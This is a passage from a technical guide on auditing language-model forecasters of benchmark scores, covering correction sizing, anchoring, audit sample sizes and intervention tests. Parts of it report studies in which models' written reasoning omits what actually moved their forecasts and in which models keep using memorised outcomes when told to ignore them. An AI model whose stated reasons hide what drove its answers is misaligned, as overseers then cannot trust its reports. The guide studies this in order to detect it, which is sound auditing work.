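When BenchPress runs on the same table, its estimate doesn't depend on the forecaster or on STAR's text features, but it still depends on the table's scores. If a leaderboard lists a wrong score for a peer, both statistical methods will use it, and so will the comparison of ranges. Agreement between the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate sets of measurements.

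The second estimate can also check the order of the models. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, BenchPress ordered them correctly 92.1% of the time. With smaller differences included, it was correct 83.8% of the time. If the baseline puts the target well above its predecessor and BenchPress puts it below, the auditor can investigate that disagreement.

### How much to trust the second estimate

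BenchPress also estimates the likely error of each prediction from two kinds of information. One is how well the table supports the prediction, including how many scores are known for the target model and for the benchmark, how closely the best-matching peer's scores follow the target's, and how many benchmarks the two share. The other is how widely the predictions spread when BenchPress estimates the same score with different settings and with twelve other methods.

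A small neural network learns from hidden scores how these signals relate to the actual error. For each new prediction it gives a risk value $r$, which is higher when a large error is more likely. To turn this into a range, Zeng and Papailiopoulos divide the actual error of each test prediction by its risk value and find the number $q$ that 90% of these ratios do not exceed. The interval is then

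$$\text{90\% interval} = \text{estimate} \pm q \times r$$

Suppose BenchPress predicts 75 for the chart-reading benchmark, with a risk value of 5, and $q$ is 2.7. The interval is 75 ± 13.5, or 61.5 to 88.5. This contains the baseline of 78 and all four references, so it can't show that the baseline is too high. The actual 90% intervals are also about 27 points wide, and even the 80% intervals are nearly 20.

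Combining the two kinds of information does little to narrow the interval. It is 27.4 points wide with disagreement alone, 29.2 with table support alone, and 27.0 with both. The combined risk value is more useful for sorting predictions. The median error was 1.8 points among the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk and 3.1 points among the 60% with the lowest risk.

The 90% is also an average over predictions like those in the test, most of which concerned models and benchmarks already well represented in the table. An unusual new model's scores could fall outside their intervals more often, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model with no close neighbour. Suitable peers are also hard to find for such a model, so the second estimate is least reliable when the auditor most needs it.

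More measurements help with both problems. In a test on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the typical width of an 80% interval fell from 32 points when BenchPress had five models' scores on the benchmark to 23 points when it had twenty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found five inexpensive tests of a target model that let BenchPress predict the rest of its published scores with a median error of 4.55 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because they chose the tests using the same table and counted the five known scores as errors of zero.

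The five tests cover science questions, general knowledge, coding and mathematics, so a vision-language model like InternVL3-78B would need a different set, but the same approach applies. If the references disagree or the risk value is high, the auditor can run five low-compute benchmarks on the target model. This gives a better second estimate and enough scores in common with other models to choose peers without relying on the baseline.

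## Judging the size of the correction

A comparison with reference models can show that a baseline estimate is too high without showing how far to lower it. This happened in the STAR worked case with the largest error, when the forecaster corrected the baseline estimate for Sony's AKI-4B on CCBench, the Chinese culture test. The forecaster noted that Sony had no experience with Chinese language or culture in AI, applied an adjustment of −6.0 and predicted 41.28, but the true score was 25.7.

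If the forecaster applied the full −6.0, the baseline was 47.28, or 21.58 points too high. The correction was in the right direction but removed only 28% of the error. Wang and colleagues conclude from this case and the Emu3_chat failure that the forecaster can identify relevant factors but may struggle to estimate how much they matter.

An auditor could not have seen this in advance from the rationale. Sony's lack of experience is a reason to lower the estimate, but it would support a correction of −3 or −20 just as well as −6. A better rationale would have included a measurement of the effect, such as how far CCBench scores fall below English test scores for other models without Chinese training.

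### Weighting two estimates by their precision

To judge a correction's size, an auditor needs something to compare it with. A good yardstick is the precision-weighted average, which combines two estimates and gives more weight to the more reliable one. Suppose the baseline estimate is 90 and its errors have a standard deviation of 6 points. The peers point to 82, with a standard deviation of 3. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so the precisions are 1/36 and 1/9. The peer estimate is four times as precise and gets four fifths of the weight:

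$$0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 82 = 83.6$$

The correction should therefore be −6.4. Moving all the way to 82 would discard the information in the baseline, and stopping at 88 would give the baseline too much weight.

This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. To drop that assumption, call the baseline $B$ and the peer estimate $P$, with standard deviations $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_P$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. If the peer estimate gets weight $w$, the combined estimate is $(1-w)B + wP$, and the variance of its error is

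$$(1-w)^2\sigma_B^2 + w^2\sigma_P^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_B\sigma_P$$

The best weight makes this variance as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero and solving gives

$$w = \frac{\sigma_B^2 - \rho\,\sigma_B\sigma_P}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_P^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_B\sigma_P}$$

With no correlation, $w$ is 36/45 = 0.8, as before. With a correlation of 0.5, it is (36 − 9)/(36 + 9 − 18) = 27/27 = 1. The best estimate is then 82, and the baseline gets no weight, because its error is on average equal to the peer estimate's error, with added noise of its own.

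With a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives 80.5, which is lower than either estimate. This result is mathematically correct but depends heavily on knowing the correlation exactly, so it is safer to cap $w$ at 1.

The two estimates are likely to be substantially correlated for benchmark scores, because the statistical method normally uses the peers' scores to calculate the baseline. Both are also based on the assumption that the target model will score about as well as similar models. AKI-4B lacked the Chinese training of its two peers, so that assumption probably made both estimates too high. If so, their average is also too high, whatever the weights.

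The standard deviations and the correlation should come from past errors. The auditor can hide a few hundred known scores, calculate the baseline and the peer estimate for each, and compare both with the true scores. STAR's uncertainty for its baseline is a poor substitute because it measures only how much the predictions vary across the 100 draws. It leaves out the random noise that the method assumes around each score, so the real errors should be larger. Agreement among the peers is also a poor substitute, as the Emu3_chat case shows.

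The yardstick can also turn an arbitrary weight into a checkable claim. The template for the chart-reading benchmark has a baseline with a standard deviation of 4 and a confidence weight of 0.8. If the errors are independent, that weight is right when the estimate from the reference models has a standard deviation of 2. The template's lower weight of 0.4 would be right for a standard deviation of 4.9.

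The same reasoning applies to InternVL3-78B. The forecaster's correction from 95.65 to 88.65 covered 97% of the distance to the predecessor's score of 88.4. If the errors are independent, that is the best choice when the standard deviation of the baseline's error is about 5.3 times that of the error from using the predecessor's score as the estimate. If the predecessor's score has an error standard deviation of about 2 points, the baseline's would have to be about 10.6. In STAR's main test, with 95% of the newer models' scores hidden, the text-augmented baseline had a root mean square error of 9.95, which is close to 10.6, so the size of this correction was reasonable despite the false statement in the rationale.

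### What STAR's confidence weight measures

STAR's confidence weight plays the same role as $w$, but the forecaster chooses it by judgement. Wang and colleagues tell the forecaster to raise it when the evidence is good and also when the baseline is uncertain. Both are sensible reasons for a larger correction, but combining them in one number makes it hard to interpret. For example, a weight of 0.8 is right both when the baseline has a standard deviation of 6 points and the evidence 3, and when they are 20 and 10. The final estimate has a standard deviation of 2.7 points in the first case and 8.9 in the second, so a reader who takes 0.8 to mean strong evidence could be badly misled.

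An auditor also can't recover the weight from the final number. AKI-4B's −6 could be an adjustment of −6 at full weight, −7.5 at a weight of 0.8, or −12 at 0.5. With a baseline of 47.28, the evidence would have pointed to 41.28, 39.78 or 35.28. The forecaster may have misjudged the evidence or trusted it too little, and an auditor needs both the unweighted adjustment and the weight to tell which.

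STAR's worked cases suggest that the weight may have had little effect. For InternVL3-78B, the baseline is 7 points too high according to the rationale, and the final estimate is exactly 7.00 points lower. A weight below 1 would have made the correction smaller. For AKI-4B on the English test, the correction is exactly +2.00, and the adjustment on CCBench is −6.0. Multiplying by a weight such as 0.85 would rarely produce whole numbers. More likely, the forecaster picked a round correction and the decimals in 88.65 come from the baseline.

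A forecaster also risks shrinking its correction twice for the same doubt. In the earlier example, evidence pointing to 82 implies an adjustment of −8 from the baseline of 90. A cautious forecaster might reduce this to −6.4. If it then applies a weight of 0.8, the correction shrinks to −5.1 and the final estimate is 84.9 instead of 83.6. The adjustment should therefore be the full difference between the evidence and the baseline, and the weight should come from measured errors.

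Asking a language model for weights can also make its answers worse. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models to give five estimates for each problem, either with or without a weight on each. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems that required updating a probability, and by 2.05 on problems that required averaging two groups. Once a model had produced weighted estimates, using its weights instead of a plain average changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from asking for the weights. The weights applied to alternative answers, not to evidence, and nobody has run the same comparison on STAR.

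### Anchoring on the baseline

A forecaster may also correct too little because of anchoring, the pull of a number already seen on a later estimate. The baseline is useful information, so staying close to it is often right. Anchoring is a problem when it keeps the forecaster closer to the baseline than the baseline's reliability justifies. Anchoring is possible in STAR because the calls for family analysis and cross-model comparison both receive the baseline along with the evidence.

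Most experiments on anchoring use irrelevant numbers, so any shift toward them is an error. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four small open models 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that showed a number. In one example, the correct answer was 27 days, and the machine showed either 15 or 49. In all four models, low numbers lowered the average answer and high numbers raised it, by 2% to 20% of the range of possible answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) found mostly similar shifts in six older open models, though the size of the shifts varied a lot.

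Newer models also differ widely. In his study of multiple estimates, Jhang used 50 factual questions and two anchors for each, one 1.5 times the true answer and the other the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator. Jhang measured the effect with an index:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

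An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as much as the anchors did. Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates were typically more than twice as high after the high anchor as after the low one. gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, so its estimates differed by about 3%. Asking for five weighted estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20, so a prompt that reduces anchoring in one model may increase it in another.

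GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. But preliminary tests showed that GPT-6.1-sol could already answer many of the questions, which left it little reason to use an anchor. A forecaster predicting an unpublished score can't recall the answer. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate. If the same is true of forecasters, anchoring will be strongest for unusual target models with little documentation, which often need the largest corrections.

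Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on management decisions, with and without an irrelevant number in the prompt. Every model's answers shifted towards the number, by an average of 16% of the answer scale, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Kraishan then set limits on reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens and recorded how many the models used, but the shift didn't reliably shrink as reasoning grew longer.

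However, the models often reasoned much less than the limits allowed. GPT-5.1 averaged just under 120 tokens at every limit above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest limit. So the experiment can't show what much longer reasoning would do. Earlier results conflict, according to Jhang's review. Two studies found weaker anchoring in reasoning models, while another found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

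Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five questions used to test the instruction, but only by about 9%, and the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

A more direct remedy is to hide the baseline until the forecaster has given its own estimate from the evidence, then combine the two with the formula for $w$. STAR's published results suggest that this would be competitive with STAR. In the main test with 95% of scores hidden, the root mean square error was 9.95 for the text-augmented baseline and 14.64 for a language model that searched for evidence without seeing the baseline. If both sets of errors average zero and are independent, the best weighted average would have an error of 8.2, compared with STAR's 8.75. It would beat STAR if the correlation between the errors was below about 0.14. The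 true correlation could easily be higher, and Wang and colleagues don't report it or test such an average.

### How far language models move on new evidence

Other experiments measure how much relevant evidence changes a model's estimate. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example in which wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely. The study used pairs of statements like these, each with one new sentence that made the conclusion more likely and another that made it less likely. Models gave a probability before and after each new sentence. In all 15 combinations of models and settings tested, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points.

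We can't tell whether those movements were the right size, because the sentences' annotators recorded only the direction. An auditor has the same problem with AKI-4B, whose lack of Chinese training is clearly a reason to lower the score but isn't enough to work out by how much.

The wording of the evidence also changed the result. When the prompt introduced the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned, the average movement shrank by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. In at least some configurations, this was partly because more probabilities moved in the wrong direction. A forecaster's correction may therefore depend on whether its input presents a predecessor's score as a table entry or as someone's report. Using the same wording for all cited scores would remove this source of variation.

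The evidence is mixed on whether language models generally correct too little or too much. Jhang describes a 2025 study, EvolveCast, that asked models for forecasts before and after they read a news item and compared the changes with those of human forecasters on the platform Metaculus. EvolveCast concluded that the models' changes were too small, although Jhang notes that its main text doesn't directly compare the sizes. In AuditForecast's factor audit, by contrast, GPT-5.4 overstated factors more often than it understated them. An auditor therefore has to measure the tendency in the forecaster's own record.

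### How people adjust statistical forecasts

There is much more evidence on corrections by people. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software produced a baseline for each product, which planners could then adjust. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often increased the error. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

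*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, gives the details for the three manufacturers. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Right direction, too small | Right direction, too large | Wrong direction | Mean error before | Mean error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward (4,013) | 33.6% | 32.0% | 34.4% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
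| Downward (3,392) | 46.5% | 25.2% | 28.3% | 46.9% | 26.6% |

Upward adjustments increased the mean error but reduced the median error from 20.2% to 17.6%. So the typical upward adjustment helped slightly, but a minority of very large mistakes raised the mean. An auditor who looked only at the median would miss those mistakes.

Larger adjustments were also more often in the right direction. Among upward adjustments, 74% of those above the median size were in the right direction, compared with 55% of those below it. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) explains that a large change takes nerve, so planners make one only when they have reliable information about something like a coming promotion. Many small changes are tinkering, or attempts to explain random movements in a sales graph. Fildes and Goodwin attribute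 the poor upward adjustments mainly to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

They report an overall improvement of 3.6 percentage points for the three manufacturers and estimate that banning upward adjustments would have raised it to more than 20. The working paper's figures support an improvement of only about 9 points, though that is still more than twice the actual gain. Downward adjustments reduced the mean error by 20.3 points, but they applied to fewer than half of the 7,405 forecasts, and the ban would have left the rest unchanged.

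The retailer's results show how a badly defined target can spoil an evaluation. Upward adjustments there increased the mean error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is deliberately higher than expected sales. The equivalent mistake with benchmarks would be to predict the score a developer will announce and then check it against a leaderboard that uses a different harness.

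These patterns may not carry over to language models. A language model doesn't risk embarrassment when it makes a large correction, as a planner does, so a large correction isn't necessarily a sign of good information. Planners' optimism has a closer parallel in language models. In the InternVL3-78B case, Wang and colleagues also tested a language model with retrieved evidence but no statistical baseline. Its reasoning relied on the assumption that newer models always improve, and its estimate was 1.2 points too high.

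### Requiring a reason

If small, poorly supported adjustments do harm, it might help to make adjusting harder. Paul Goodwin tested three changes to the procedure in an experiment published as *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). One kept the statistical forecast unless the person explicitly asked to change it, and another required a written reason for any change. With both, people used the statistical forecast better and were more accurate. The third, which asked people for the size of the adjustment instead of a revised forecast, was less successful.

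Few companies seem to record the reasons for forecast adjustments well. *Against your better judgment?* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of whom said that their company recorded these reasons. But Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. The paper recommends limiting adjustments, requiring managers to justify them in writing and checking the results afterwards.

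Requiring a written reason for a correction probably deters a language model less than it deters a person. The effort of writing one may discourage a busy planner from tinkering, but a language model can easily produce a plausible paragraph for any correction. STAR's error fell when the forecaster wrote out its reasoning, but reasoning before an answer is different from having to justify a departure from the default.

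Keeping the baseline by default is easier to transfer. The forecaster would first decide whether to change the baseline, and software would accept a change only if the record contained checked evidence and a calculated size for the change. STAR instead calls for an adjustment on every prediction. Goodwin's less successful method also called for adjustments, but that result comes from a study of people and may not apply to language models.

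### Scoring corrections when the results arrive

Once the true scores are available, the auditor can calculate how much each correction helped:

$$\text{gain} = |\text{baseline} - \text{true score}| - |\text{final estimate} - \text{true score}|$$

A positive gain means the correction reduced the error. Fildes and colleagues used a similar measure with the sign reversed and divided it by actual sales to compare products that sold in very different quantities. Benchmark scores already share a scale of 0 to 100, so a gain in points is easier to interpret than one divided by the actual score.

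Three of STAR's five worked cases include enough information to calculate the gain. Wang and colleagues report only the size of the error for the two successes, so the true score could be on either side of the estimate. The last row assumes that the forecaster applied the full −6.0.

| Case | Baseline | Correction | Final error | Gain | Share of needed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B, English MMBench | 95.65 | −7.00 | 0.15 | 6.70 or 7.00 | 98% or 102% |
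| AKI-4B, English MMBench | 66.53 | +2.00 | 0.27 | 1.46 or 2.00 | 88% or 116% |
| AKI-4B, CCBench | 47.28 | −6.00 | 15.58 | 6.00 | 28% |

The correction in the CCBench prediction removed 6 points of error, at least three times as much as AKI-4B's correction on the English test, but Wang and colleagues classify the prediction as a failure. Its final error was large mainly because the baseline was poor. An audit should judge corrections by how much error they remove, and use the final error to decide whether the prediction was good enough to use. Neither Emu3_chat nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet can be scored this way, because their published cases omit the baseline.

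A positive average gain can hide corrections that are consistently too small. To check for this, the auditor can calculate the multiplier that would have fitted the past cases best. If $c_i$ is the correction in case $i$ and $d_i$ is the true score minus the baseline, the multiplier that minimizes the squared error is

$$k = \frac{\sum c_i d_i}{\sum c_i^2}$$

Suppose the forecaster made corrections of −4, +2 and −6 where it needed −6, −1 and −10. Then $k$ is (24 − 2 + 60)/(16 + 4 + 36) = 82/56, or about 1.46, so the corrections would have worked better if they had been nearly 50% larger. A value below 1 would mean the corrections were too large. With only three cases, the result could easily be due to chance, and any multiplier needs testing on new cases before use.

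The auditor should calculate the average gain and $k$ separately for upward and downward corrections, and for small and large ones. In the manufacturers' data, the modest overall improvement combined a large gain from downward adjustments with a loss from upward ones. The auditor should fix the boundary between small and large before seeing the results, because trying several boundaries will eventually produce an impressive difference by chance. Counting the corrections that went in the wrong direction also helps, since those always increase the error.

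The Trip.com framework makes this comparison automatically. When actual ticket sales arrive, it compares them with both the baseline and the revised forecast, then stores a note about the event and how large the revision should have been. Later forecasts can retrieve these notes. Liao and colleagues don't compare this memory with other methods, so its effect on accuracy is uncertain. It also complicates an audit, because the forecaster changes slightly from case to case as it learns from each result. For a clean test, the auditor would have to freeze the memory.

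### How many results an audit needs

STAR's corrections had an average gain of 0.78 points with 95% of the newer models' scores hidden. Individual gains vary much more than that, so a few dozen cases may not be enough to distinguish a real improvement from luck. The number needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times s}{g}\right)^2$$

Here $g$ is the average gain the auditor wants to detect and $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual gains. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. Wang and colleagues don't report $s$. If it is 4 points, the auditor needs (2.8 × 4/0.78)², or about 206 independent cases. If it is 6 points, the auditor needs about 464.

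The sizes of the corrections limit $s$, the standard deviation of the gains. A correction of 3 points can't improve or worsen an estimate by more than 3 points, so $s$ can't exceed the root mean square of the corrections. An auditor can therefore plan for the worst case before any true scores are available.

Predictions for the same target model are not independent. If the forecaster misjudges a model's training, it may get that model's scores wrong on many benchmarks at once. With an average of $m$ predictions per model and a correlation of $r$ between their gains, the required number rises by a factor of roughly

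$$1 + (m-1)r$$

STAR's main test had 1,488 hidden scores from 91 models, or about 16 per model. At that ratio, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the requirement from 206 predictions to about 520, and a correlation of 0.4 would raise it to about 1,470, almost the entire test. Correlations between models from the same family and between scores on related benchmarks would increase it further. STAR's published variation between runs isn't enough to determine the requirement, because all five runs used the same 91 models.

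To allow for this, the auditor can resample whole models instead of individual predictions when estimating the uncertainty of the average gain. Ideally, the auditor would keep whole families together. Splitting the results makes small gains harder to detect. If an auditor divides 206 independent cases equally into four groups by the direction and size of the correction, each group has about 52 cases, and the auditor can reliably detect only gains of about 1.6 points or more. Detecting a gain of 0.78 in every group would take more than 800 independent cases in total.

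## Testing whether the cited evidence moved the number

A forecaster can cite a true and relevant score and make a correction of a sensible size without having used that score to reach its number. Detecting this requires an intervention test, in which the auditor changes the evidence and reruns the forecaster. Repeating the arithmetic or waiting for the true result won't reveal it.

### How a true citation can have no influence

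If you ask a language model for the capital of Uganda and give it a document that names Kampala, it will probably answer Kampala and cite the document, though it would have given the same answer without it. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, traced what makes Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, add such a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated one. Then they copied activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, from one run into the other, a few at a time. After each copy, they measured whether the model was more likely to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop.

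The model's decision to cite the document depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared there. Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to another was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the responsible parts of the network by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers.

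This suggests that the answer and the citation came from partly separate processes. The evidence covers one small model and short factual questions, and van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers. If benchmark forecasters work similarly, they may cite a predecessor because its name resembles the target model's, regardless of what produced the number.

A forecaster that cites peers and stays close to the baseline can also add no information, because the baseline already reflects those peers' scores.

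The forecaster may also settle on a number before it writes any reasons. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a model trained for forecasting answer immediately, without reasoning, and it mostly gave the answer it would have reached anyway. The model had already read the news articles in its prompt, so they could still have influenced the forecast, but the reasoning it normally writes probably has much less effect.

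### Five tests and their predicted results

Suppose a forecaster writes that four peers scored 70, 72, 74 and 76 on the chart-reading benchmark, and that the target model should score 73, their average. An auditor can work out from this how far each edit should move the answer. The auditor should write these predictions down before running the tests, because almost any movement can look meaningful afterwards.

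| Test | Edit | Predicted answer | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a reference model | Delete the peer that scored 76 | 72 | −1 |
| Change its score | Lower the 76 to 68 | 71 | −2 |
| Replace it with an irrelevant model | Swap it for a much older and smaller model that scored 40 | 72 | −1 |
| Hide all names | Use neutral labels for the models and the benchmark | 73 | 0 |
| Change evidence the forecaster called unimportant | Raise a rejected model's score from 81 to 89 | 73 | 0 |

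Removal is the simplest test but often a weak one. Deleting the peer that scored 72 would raise the average by only a third of a point, so an honest forecaster would hardly change its answer. Changing a score gives a clearer result, because lowering any of the four by 8 points lowers the average by 8/4 = 2 points. The replacement test shows whether the forecaster considers relevance, because one that averages every number in its input would drop to 64.

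Forecasters also vary from run to run. If the answers to identical inputs have a standard deviation $s$, and the auditor runs each version $n$ times, the difference between the two averages has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96 \times s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 1 point and 20 runs per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions' means is about 0.6 points. An observed fall of 1.8 points would fit the predicted fall of 2 and rule out zero, while a fall of 0.3 would rule out the prediction. Detecting the change of a third of a point expected from deleting the peer at 72 would take about 140 runs per version.

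Running the original and all five edits 20 times each means 120 runs, which would cost $1.20 to $2.40 at STAR's one or two cents per prediction.

Some results will be ambiguous. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour by editing prompts, handles this with two thresholds. An edit counts as effective if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is 15 points or less. For a predicted fall of 2 points, an auditor could count a fall of 1.4 or more as influence and 0.6 or less as no influence, and leave anything in between undecided.

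When the forecaster starts from a baseline, the predicted change also depends on the confidence weight. In the template for the chart-reading benchmark, the peers' mean determines half of the adjustment and the weight is 0.8. Lowering one of the three peers' scores by 8 points should lower the final estimate by 8/3 × 1/2 × 0.8, or about 1.1 points. STAR's explanations don't include a rule for combining the evidence, so an auditor can usually predict only the direction of the change.

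### Making the edit reach the forecaster

The auditor must keep the baseline fixed during these tests. Recalculating it after editing a peer's score in the table could move the final number even if the forecaster ignores that peer. The auditor must also remove the old score from everything the forecaster reads, including the retrieved documents. In STAR, this means rerunning the family analysis and the cross-model comparison, because the aggregation call reads their summaries, which may contain the old score.

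The edit should look ordinary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a method for finding omissions in summaries, requires that an edit change the fact rather than reword it, keep the same type of expression, and remain plausible in context. Changing "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds" meets these conditions, and so does changing a peer's figure from 76 to 68.

Rewording is still useful as a control because it shows how much the answer moves when the evidence stays the same. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applied both kinds of edit to a question-answering agent. The agent kept its answer in 92% of cases when only the wording changed, but responded correctly to only 69% of the edits that changed the meaning. In one example, the edit deletes the passage that gives a museum founder's birthplace, so the agent should stop naming the city. A benchmark forecaster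 that still answers 73 after all the peers are removed from its evidence would be making the same kind of mistake as an agent that still names the city.

Sarfati and colleagues ran a removal test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. They deleted articles from its prompt and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals. In 23% of the cases where a deletion had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not reflect it. Across all deletions, changes in the forecast and changes in the reasoning had a correlation of only 0.22.

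When the researchers inserted fabricated evidence, the forecaster concealed its influence much less often, in only 2.9% of cases. An auditor who tests only with fabricated evidence could therefore underestimate how often the forecaster conceals the influence of evidence.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes' readings correlated with the changes in the forecast at 0.57 and predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. This is promising, but an auditor needs access to a model's activations to use probes, which excludes GPT-5.1, STAR's main forecaster.

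### Hiding the names

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid the names from GPT-5.5, its median error rose from 3.50 to 4.70 points, and it lost its advantage over BenchPress (4.63). The five peers and their scores were identical in both versions, so the advantage came from what GPT-5.5 recalled when it saw the names, whether background knowledge or the missing score itself. A rationale that cited only the peers' scores would omit that knowledge, even if it quoted every score correctly. We don't know whether GPT-5.5 would have written such a rationale, because the prompt told it not to explain its answers. The version without names also hid the benchmark's scale, which may account for a small part of the increase in error.

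Hiding only the models' names would help explain the advantage. A forecaster normally has to know both the model and the benchmark to recall a particular score, so if most of the advantage remains, it probably comes from knowledge of the benchmark. This isn't conclusive, because a forecaster might recognize a famous model from its scores.

Hiding names also removes legitimate information, so a larger error doesn't prove that the forecaster was recalling answers. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) separates recall from legitimate use of names with a control model whose training data ended before the outcomes. Suppose names reduce the error by 1.2 points for a forecaster that could have seen the outcomes and by 0.5 points for one that could not. Recall would then account for about 0.7 points, assuming both forecasters otherwise use the names equally well.

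Names matter less in some tasks. *SocietyBench* (2026) replaced the names and shifted the dates in five news events, including a tariff dispute and a possible stock-market delisting. Restoring the real names and dates changed the calibration measure by only 1.0 point on average. Five events are too few to generalize from, but the contrast with BenchPress is a good reason to measure the effect separately for each task.

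An auditor can also measure recall without hiding anything. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks the model whether it remembers the direction of each outcome, then tests whether its forecasts are more informative where recall is more likely. For benchmarks, the auditor could ask the forecaster whether the true score was above or below the baseline. If the corrections help mainly where the forecaster seems to remember the answer, its record is weak evidence of how well it will do on new models.

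### Telling a forecaster to ignore what it knows

A backtest runs a forecaster on past questions and compares its answers with the known outcomes. Researchers sometimes try to prevent leakage by telling the model to use only information from before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

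Of these questions, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and 276 resolved after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. If the models had followed this instruction, they should have done about equally well on both groups, but they did better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the original gap in Brier scores.

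The newer questions were not much harder. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one, a difference of 0.011. After the instruction, the gap was still 0.064 for the six standard models and 0.086 for the three trained to reason at length.

Comparing two models on the same questions gives even better evidence. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have seen the outcomes, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23.

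The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, possibly because the training data contained so much about major political events. A famous model's score on a popular benchmark may be similarly hard to suppress.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason before answering, and checked the reasoning for contradictions and references to later events. The reasoning was logically consistent in 99.4% of cases for the reasoning models and 96.7% for the standard models, and free of later information in 98.8% and 98.2%, respectively. But the reasoning models had a larger gap, at 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the standard models.

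The comparison between the two types of model is fairly weak, since it includes only three reasoning models and the types differ by only 0.6 percentage points in clean reasoning. More importantly, nearly all the reasoning passed the check, yet both types still did better on questions whose answers they could have seen.

A Gemini model was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. Its reasoning described such ceasefires as rare and gave a starting point of 10–20%, but its final answer was 4%. There was no ceasefire. A reader can't tell from the reasoning whether the drop to 4% came from ordinary judgement or a memory of the outcome.

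### What this means for backtests

A backtest should use only outcomes that became public after the forecaster's training data ended. Telling the forecaster to ignore what it knows about later events, or checking its reasoning for mentions of them, isn't an adequate substitute.

Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024. If so, STAR's main test meets this standard, because every target model came out later. The tests on hidden benchmarks don't meet it, so the main test's 0.78-point average gain is better evidence of forecasting ability than the much larger gains on those benchmarks.

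Leakage can be possible without affecting the results. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) compares forecasts about the completion of late-stage cancer trials. Claude's lead in the forecasting score was only 0.010 on 93 trials whose outcomes it could have seen and GPT-5.5 could not, but 0.237 on 43 trials whose outcomes neither could have seen. If memory had produced Claude's lead, the lead should have been larger on the first set. Both models may still have remembered some outcomes, but memory doesn't explain Claude's lead.

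### Finding influential evidence that the forecaster didn't cite

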